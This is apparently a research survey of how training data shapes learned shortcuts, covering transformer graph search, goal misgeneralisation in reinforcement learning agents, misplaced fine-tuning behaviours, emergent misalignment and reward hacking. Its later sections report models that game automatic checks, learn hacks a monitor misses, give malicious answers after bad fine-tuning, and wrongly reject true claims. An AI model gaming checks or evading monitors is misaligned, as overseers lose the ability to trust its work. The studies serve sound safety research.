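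They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. The model trained on ordinary random graphs did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included such problems. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all the test sets, including ordinary random graphs. Another model, trained on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12, could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing higher. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models learn little about distances much greater than those in their training data.

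Building problems in this way is far more efficient than discarding most of them, but it only removes the cues that the designers thought of. It also suits search problems better than logic problems, because a search problem can offer several similar branches, whereas the number of rules in a logic problem is tied to the answer. The successes aren't directly comparable, because Saparov and colleagues used over a thousand times as many training examples as Zhang and colleagues.

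Balanced data didn't help with larger graphs. With eight layers and a fixed width, fewer of 14 random starting points led to a successful model as the maximum graph size grew. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models didn't consistently need less training. Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Saparov and colleagues found that their successful models merge sets of reachable nodes, which can double in size with every layer, so eight layers could in principle cover far more nodes than these graphs contain. Training can therefore fail to find a solution reliably even when the architecture has the capacity for one.

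### When the capacity is unknown

For few tasks does a theorem give the model's exact capacity. If the examples have a measurable difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps or the length of a path, one can estimate the limit by plotting accuracy against difficulty and looking for a sharp drop. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, this drop came just beyond $3^L$. A sensible next step is to train new models with difficulty limits just below, at and above the drop, and compare them on examples where the known shortcut fails. Average accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide here, because the two-layer transformer trained on unfiltered data was almost perfect on it.

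Accuracy can drop because the training data contains too few difficult examples, even when the model has enough capacity. The model that Saparov and colleagues trained on ordinary random graphs failed at a lookahead of 5 for this reason, and a stricter filter would have made the problem worse. Repeating the test with difficulty levels equally represented helps tell the two causes apart. If accuracy still drops at the same difficulty, and the drop moves to harder examples only when the model has more layers, capacity is the more likely cause.

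A single number may also fail to capture difficulty. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studied models that had to learn the connections of a directed graph from separate training examples, without seeing the whole graph in the input. Their success depended on the type of graph. For natural text, which often has no agreed measure of difficulty, the capacity result is more useful as a warning against upweighting every high-loss example than as a guide to filtering.

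### When the model writes out intermediate steps

Ye and colleagues considered only models that answer immediately, but many language models write out intermediate steps first, and this changes which problems are within their capacity. For example, a model can write out a depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbour of the current node, or back one node if there is none, until it reaches the goal. A model that answers immediately needs five layers to predict the connection between the ends of a 100-node path, because the ends are 99 edges apart and four layers reach only 81. A model that writes out its search can follow the same path one edge at a time.

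Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search on graphs of N nodes. The size of each layer, measured as attention heads times width times numerical precision, has to grow only about as fast as N log N, whereas a single layer would have to grow as fast as N². With more layers, the model can look further ahead before it chooses a step. A model with k layers can look $1+2^{k-3}$ edges ahead for k of at least 3, which is 2 edges with three layers and 9 with six.

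For such a model, the right filter is whether the network can compute each step in a single pass, rather than how long the whole solution is. A long solution can stay in the training data if its steps are easy, but a short one that skips several steps at once may have to be removed or rewritten to include the missing steps.

A model with enough capacity for each step may still fail to learn the search. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer model can learn it from suitably chosen training data and apply it to new graphs. Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer models learned to predict the next step of a depth-first search at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

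Training that rewards only the final answer is a harder case, because the written steps don't have to perform the search. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyses when longer reasoning during such training helps a model on unfamiliar data. The main condition is that the training method penalises shortcut solutions more strongly than the solution that generalises. A model may still earn a reward by guessing correctly on a problem it can't solve in the steps available, so limiting problem difficulty probably makes sense here too, but the capacity theorem doesn't cover this case.

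## Choosing training levels for reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards instead of labels, can also learn shortcuts. Suppose an agent controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, going to the corner earns nearly as much as going to the cheese. An agent that learns to go to the corner will still find its way through new mazes, but it will walk past cheese that lies elsewhere.

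In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy goal (the corner) instead of the true goal (the cheese). An agent that got stuck or wandered at random would instead have a failure of capability.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels (different layouts of the game) that all had the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

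An agent can also hit the coin by accident on its way. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level still collected 59% of randomly placed coins. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it, and used that rate as a baseline.

They then placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, which greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't test any share between 0% and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

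Coin placement also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theory of when this can happen. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its expected return in a level θ is the average total reward it earns there, with later rewards counting less:

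$$V(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor just below one. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in that level and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

With γ = 0.999, a mouse that takes the shortest path to cheese 20 steps away has a return of 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has a return of zero, so its regret is 0.98. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy has a return of zero and a regret of zero.

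A distinguishing level is one in which a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still have regret above some constant C under the true goal. It plays the same role as a conflicting example in supervised learning. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so training there never discourages pursuing the proxy goal.

### Why a small share of distinguishing levels can fail

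Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of this mixture, and rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average regret is at most α.

Since no optimiser finds the exact best policy, suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is within this tolerance. When 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the cheese is always 20 steps away, the corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.0098 in training. Its average regret rises to 0.98 if every level is distinguishing after deployment.

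The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy. Whether it does also depends on which goal is easier to learn. A share of distinguishing levels above ε isn't necessarily safe. If the policy loses only 0.5 on each of these levels by pursuing the proxy, it stays within the tolerance until the share α exceeds 2ε.

### Why minimising the worst regret removes the problem

The alternative is to train against an adversary, a program that chooses the distribution of levels Λ on which the current policy has the most regret:

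$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this measure however rare distinguishing levels are, because the adversary is free to choose only those levels. If the policy can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture it meets after training. If the adversary finds a distribution with slightly less regret than the worst one, the bound rises by the difference.

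Getting within ε of the lowest worst-case regret, as this guarantee requires, may be much harder than getting within ε of the best average return, and the theorem doesn't show that any practical algorithm can do it. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent sees only part of the level. If the cheese may be on the left or the right and the mouse can't see which, some regret is unavoidable, and the objective gives no incentive to reduce regret on other levels below that amount.

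Group DRO is the supervised counterpart, but it minimises the worst loss instead of the worst regret. This difference matters for agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that searched for levels with the lowest return, and in most settings about 80% of the levels it collected had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Impossible levels have zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret isn't rewarded for choosing them.

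### Thresholds under fixed sampling

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated the agents on distinguishing levels. The table, which also includes CoinRun, gives the approximate share at which agents trained on a fixed mixture pursued the true goal.

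| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys too | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| CoinRun | reach the coin | reach the right-hand end | coin in a random place | 2%, the smallest share tried |

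As with classifiers, the threshold depends on how strongly the input favours the shortcut. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in just one layer, fixed sampling was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish layers made the agents much more likely to pursue the dish.

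Longer training helped only a little. In the same environment, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even training for 1.5 billion steps achieved less than training with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

Stopping training too early can leave an agent pursuing the proxy even when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are common. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. The agent first learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese.

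Adding distinguishing levels late in training may also be risky. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object and then another, and found that preferences for the first object's features persisted. In the runs they analysed for this, each maze contained only the current goal object, so nothing penalised the old preference. Distinguishing levels would penalise it, but the result is still a reason to include them from the start.

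### How level replay and ACCEL find distinguishing levels

Choosing the share by hand requires knowing which proxy the agent will learn, and this is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the colour. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely more on shape. Regret-based methods don't require anyone to know the proxy, because they look for any level in which the agent performs worse than it could.

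Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method that stores levels with high learning potential and returns to them. They estimated this potential from the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) adapted the method to regret, with a guarantee that holds if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used alternates between two steps:

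1. Sample new levels from the original mixture, run the agent on them without training it, and estimate its regret. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
2. Draw levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update their estimates.

ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a third step that makes small random changes to training levels, estimates the regret on the results, and stores those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but they could not move the cheese. An edited copy of a distinguishing level therefore normally remained distinguishing.

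This third step helps when distinguishing levels are rare. Based on the reported settings, a run of 200 million training steps with level replay samples roughly 3 million new levels. If 1% of them are distinguishing, that gives about 30,000, more than enough to fill the store. If 0.001% are distinguishing, there are only about 30, and replay can only repeat them, while ACCEL can turn each one into many variants.

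Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used an exact solver to compute the best possible return, which is feasible only in simple environments.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while fixed sampling needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. Level replay with the practical estimator was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. Even some of the better agents had blind spots, positions where they failed to reach the cheese.

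Regret-based training took roughly twice as long as fixed sampling (80 minutes compared with 40 in the two cheese environments), because the agent must also try out levels it doesn't train on. The 1.5-billion-step runs suggest that this extra experience doesn't explain the whole advantage.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than fixed sampling. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and the distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests. An agent rarely opens the chests quickly by chance in these levels, so its highest return so far is well below what is possible, and the estimated regret is too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, because the biased estimates also guided its edits. ACCEL succeeded with the exact solver.

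The same weakness is most extreme when a mouse has never reached the cheese in a level. Its highest and current returns there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero even if the cheese is easy to reach. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes the opposite error, in which an estimate overemphasises levels where the agent did badly by chance.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimator based on how far the agent's return falls below what the agent had predicted during the episode. In mazes with locked doors, it identified difficult levels better than existing estimators. To exclude impossible levels, it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This could also discard a distinguishing level in which the agent pursues the proxy every time, so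 the estimator needs to be tested separately on goal misgeneralisation.

### When there are no distinguishing levels to find

If the original mixture contains no distinguishing levels, replay can't find any. ACCEL can't either when its edits leave the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, separate it from the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original mixture contained none.

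The designer doesn't have to know that the corner is the proxy, but does have to provide edits that can move the cheese out of the corner. This is easy in a maze, but harder when a simulator holds the relevant feature constant. The theorem has the same limit, since it covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

### Dependence on a correct reward

All these methods also assume that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Designers may have checked the reward mainly in common situations, where the two agree. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high measured regret in those levels, so the adversary selects them more often and training pushes the mouse back towards the corner.

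The danger resembles that of upweighting mislabelled examples. A sensible precaution is to check that the rewards match the intended goal in a sample of the levels with the highest estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how to train an agent when the right reward in such levels is uncertain.

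## Mixing and filtering fine-tuning data for language models

Developers usually train a language model first on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses (fine-tuning). The fine-tuning examples come from many separate datasets, such as one for mathematics, one for code and one for declining dangerous requests. Each dataset tends to have its own phrasing and formatting, which a model can learn to treat as cues for how to respond.

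In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours to this cause. (Post-training covers fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that often follows it.) When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, so the form of the question probably triggered the contradiction.

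The shortcuts a language model learns in fine-tuning are harder to define than a classifier's. Every picture in Waterbirds has a correct label, but a dataset of examples in which the model contradicts the user shows only that it should sometimes do so. The examples rarely show when it shouldn't, so a person has to decide where the limit is.

### Finding a misplaced behaviour and tracing it to the data

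Murray and colleagues built one tool to find misplaced behaviours and another to trace them to training examples. The search tool, SURF, needs only the model's responses. A person first writes a rubric, a description of the behaviour and of when it is inappropriate. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which Murray and colleagues took from an existing fine-tuning dataset. It then repeats four steps:

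1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. One round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. Run the tested model on each prompt and have another language model score the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
4. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it, and draw attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

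With $s_j$ for the score of kept prompt j and $A_j$ for its attributes, the weight of attribute a is

$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j$$

An attribute that appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80 gets a weight of 170, so it is drawn in the next round about twice as often as one that appears in a single prompt with a score of 85. Separate searches end up with different kinds of prompts, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

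They examined 75 final prompts for each model and behaviour. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, wrongly contradicted the user on 85% of them, Haiku 4.5 on 52% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. Because SURF selects prompts that make models fail, these figures are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. But for most of the behaviours tested, models still failed in tens of percent of attempts when the prompts were reworded, so the failures didn't depend only on the exact wording.

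The tracing tool, TURF, requires the training data, which Ai2 has published for Tülu 3. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every request and ten of every response, and a program sorts the request descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning. For a given failure, TURF then works backwards:

1. Pick out the description of the response that best captures what went wrong, such as "provides extensive code examples".
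2. Find the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. Count how often each cluster of request descriptions occurs among those examples.
4. Report the feature of the failing request whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. Of the 1,000 matches for this failure, 831 had a request with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. A feature can also be frequent among the matches because it is common everywhere, so it makes sense to compare its frequency there with its frequency in the whole dataset.

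Counting matches shows only a correlation, but Murray and colleagues confirmed another cue by editing the input. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of requests contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. About 65% of that dataset's responses used a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it often made up incorrect output for the code. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had not removed this behavior.

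### Adding counterexamples to a stock phrase

Murray and colleagues also changed the training data. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users, for instance by rejecting a false premise. Around 250 of them reject a question of the form "When did X invent Y?", such as one asking when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The resulting model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

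The shortcut here is the stock phrase, which predicts a rejection in all of those 250 examples. A conflicting example asks about a true invention in the same words and receives an ordinary answer. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of both kinds of example. The models rejected fewer true inventions when the data contained fewer rejections in this form or more conflicting examples. In every case, they still rejected over 90% of the false inventions, as intended.

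Leaving out the whole dataset of 11,000 examples lowered the rate of wrong rejections further than leaving out only the examples with the phrase "When did X invent Y?" This suggests that the other examples had made the model more inclined to contradict people in general. A developer who searched the data only for that phrase would miss them. These experiments did not include the reinforcement learning that normally follows fine-tuning, and Murray and colleagues have preliminary evidence that it can either weaken or strengthen such habits.

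Very few examples can create this kind of habit. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples (0.02%) teach the model that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

### How much bad data produces emergent misalignment

Tülu 3's rejections were correct in training but wrong elsewhere. Fine-tuning data can also contain bad responses. A model fine-tuned on bad responses in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can begin to give malicious responses to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o in 2025.

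In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much bad fine-tuning data it takes to make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad responses, then asked it 44 questions on other topics. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples gave subtly incorrect health advice, or when 75% contained insecure code.

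Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because models fine-tuned on code tend to answer questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues also caution that 25% is not a lower bound, since earlier work changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of deliberately corrupted data.

To examine the models' internal activity, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned responses, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

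The persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, for both code and health advice, even though none of the responses to the test questions were misaligned. Monitoring the feature could therefore give an early warning, although Wang and colleagues selected it using models they already knew were misaligned. Finding the right feature for an unknown problem would be harder.

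The persona may also explain how a narrow dataset can have such broad effects. A model can fit examples of bad health advice by learning to give bad advice about health, or by imitating a character who gives bad advice about everything. Wang and colleagues think that the model learns such characters in pretraining, which would make the broader behavior easy to pick up.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, covering code, finance, health and law. They contradict themselves about the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data. In the abstract, they write that it greatly reduces performance in the field concerned but does not affect moral alignment, while in the results section they call both effects insignificant. Their graphs show a noticeable loss of moral alignment only when more than 75% of the data is incorrect, and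 no such loss for code at any share.

The paper's baseline is another problem. The point for 100% correct data in its graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so a drop between 100% and 90% combines the effect of incorrect data with the effect of fine-tuning itself. A fair comparison needs a model fine-tuned on correct data alone. The paper doesn't establish a threshold of 10%.

The kind of error also affects how much bad data it takes to change a model's behavior. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 small models on data in which they had corrupted between 25% and 100% of the responses. When they wrote a quarter of the responses backwards, the models wrote nearly all of their own responses backwards. When they swapped in answers to other questions, they had to corrupt all of the responses before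 the models gave irrelevant answers almost every time. Writing backwards is a consistent rule that a model can apply to any answer, whereas randomly swapped answers follow no such rule. It is still surprising that a quarter of the data outweighed the rest, and larger models may not behave the same way.

| Bad responses in the fine-tuning data | Share of the data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or incorrect health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | persona feature more active, no misaligned responses |
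| Subtly incorrect health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | mild misalignment |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | mild misalignment |
| Incorrect financial, health or legal advice (Ouyang and colleagues) | above 75% | noticeable loss of moral alignment |
| Text written backwards (Scaria and colleagues) | 25%, the smallest share tested | nearly all responses backwards |
| Answers to other questions (Scaria and colleagues) | 100% | nearly all responses irrelevant |

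### Response length as a hidden cue

Fine-tuning on good data can reverse emergent misalignment, and apparently very little data is needed. Wang and colleagues took a model they had misaligned by training it on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its responses to the test questions were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. But the model fine-tuned on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so data from another field seems to reduce the broader misalignment more effectively than it removes the insecure coding itself.

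Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a superficial difference between good and bad examples can make a model's recovery from misalignment look faster than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and in one version of the experiment it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again.

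The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have tied the change in behaviour to the length of its answers. The experiments used a single model, and most used a single dataset, so they don't show that length explains the recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But they give a reason to match good and bad examples for length and format before comparing them, as one would balance the backgrounds for each class of bird.

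### When clean data strengthens a trait

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean examples to the training data strengthened an unwanted trait instead of diluting it. The trait in their main experiment was a harmless tendency to reply in German.

Clarke and colleagues instructed one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so no example contained a German word. Other work had shown that a model can still pass on a trait to a copy of itself through such data, an effect called subliminal learning. For clean examples, they used lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures and asked them everyday questions.

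| Lists that carry the trait | Clean lists | German replies when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

In these mixtures, the models never replied in German to prompts without the name. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German replies were most common when 30% of the lists carried the trait. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the 5,000 trait-carrying lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German replies. Removing the name from every example reduced German replies to zero in all nine mixtures that Clarke and colleagues tried.

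The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning and language models. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this error rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

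### How contrast moves the effect to the cue

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a linear regression on two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael). In the trait-carrying examples, the two always occur together. Let the task feature have size 1, the cue size s, and the trait strength θ. Any pair of coefficients that satisfies

$$\beta_{\text{task}}+s\,\beta_{\text{cue}}=\theta$$

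fits those examples perfectly. An ℓ2 penalty favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which divides the effect in proportion to the squared sizes of the features. The cue's share is then

$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

If the cue has 0.3 times the scale of the task feature, its share is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. An everyday question that includes the name has the cue but not the number task, so the model shows at most 8% of the trait, which may be too little to produce a single German reply.

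Clean lists contain the task feature without the trait, so they push $\beta_{\text{task}}$ towards zero. To fit the trait-carrying examples, the cue's coefficient then has to account for nearly all of θ. With $n_p$ trait-carrying examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the full formula for the cue's share is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\frac{c}{n_p}+\frac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the original one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the cue, and their ratio a/c equals s². Taking a = 9 and c = 100, which corresponds to a scale of 0.3, gives these values:

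| Trait-carrying examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Cue's share L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | none | 8% |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 1 | 33% |

The formula matches several of the experimental results. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and responses, which have little in common with number lists, brought German replies back to 0%. With 100,000 clean lists, the model learned the trait only when there were also about 500 or more trait-carrying lists, so clean data can't make up for having too few trait-carrying lists.

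Other results don't fit the formula. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without any clean data when it had 50,000 or more trait-carrying lists, although the formula caps the cue's share at 8% in that case. The effect also disappeared in Gemma when Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser with plain gradient descent. They treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

The clean lists conflict with the rule "number lists go with German", but they agree with the rule "Michael goes with German", so adding more of them doesn't weaken that second rule. The patch in the digit experiment works the same way, as did the coloured squares on dogs and ships described earlier. Clean lists written for users called Michael would conflict with the rule about Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as names,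 templates and tags, but they haven't tested this remedy.

Checking each dataset separately can miss such effects. Anyone who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the trait-carrying lists alone would have seen no German replies and might have approved the lists. It is safer to fine-tune on the complete mixture, with and without the dataset being checked, and to test prompts that contain features found only in that dataset.

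### What filtering by outcome leaves behind

Developers often fine-tune on responses that a model has written itself. They generate many responses and keep only those that pass an automatic check. However, a model may pass the check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied filtering with arithmetic puzzles whose solutions they could verify independently of the automatic check. They collected responses from a stronger model and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed without solving the puzzle. The filter could not remove them because it tested only whether a response passed the check.

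These few examples had a large effect during reinforcement learning. Without prior fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to exploit the check. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on the filtered responses before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking then rose quickly from near zero in all of them except Llama 3.1 8B, where it stayed near zero, and it peaked at 80% to 90% of responses in two models. Whether the same data is harmful can therefore depend on the model.

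Khalifa and colleagues also compared fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares made all three models tested start hacking earlier, and made two of them hack more by the end. They attribute this to the share alone, since the size of the set didn't change. But the number of hacks also rose, from 100 to 400, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

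Even a perfect check of the final answers may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed every hack from the training data and still produced a model that hacked more often. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Generate responses to coding problems with a prompt that encourages reward hacking.
2. Keep only responses that don't hack. This left 146 examples.
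3. Fine-tune on these responses without the encouraging prompt.

Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, it remained higher than after standard training, which used the same prompt throughout.

The likely reason is that the filter checked the final answers, while the model also learned from the reasoning. About half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on such passages can teach a model to reason about the tests even when the answers that follow are honest. Some of the effect may be subliminal, but that can't explain all of it, because the responses came from GPT-4o-mini and also affected other models.

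Some readers of the post objected that the filter might have missed some hacks because it relied on a language model as the judge. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had read many of the examples themselves, removed two or three missed hacks, and seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another objection was that the experiment doesn't isolate the role of the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable to test this directly by fine-tuning on the answers alone.

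Filtering can also fail during reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a monitor to flag suspected reward hacks and dropped the flagged responses from training, but models still learned to hack in ways the monitor missed.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) proposes filtering responses by scoring their intermediate steps as well as their outcomes, and keeping those whose reasoning is good and consistent with the final result. Such a filter might have caught some of the suspicious passages in Azarbal and colleagues' data, though it depends on a second model that can judge reasoning reliably.

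Developers can also repair the check and keep inspecting the responses that pass it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, describes searching the training tasks for flaws beforehand, auditing responses throughout training and giving confirmed hacks a reward of zero. By the developers' count, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses. That figure excludes any hacks the audits missed, and Khalifa and colleagues found that a share of about 1% can matter if those responses later become fine-tuning data.

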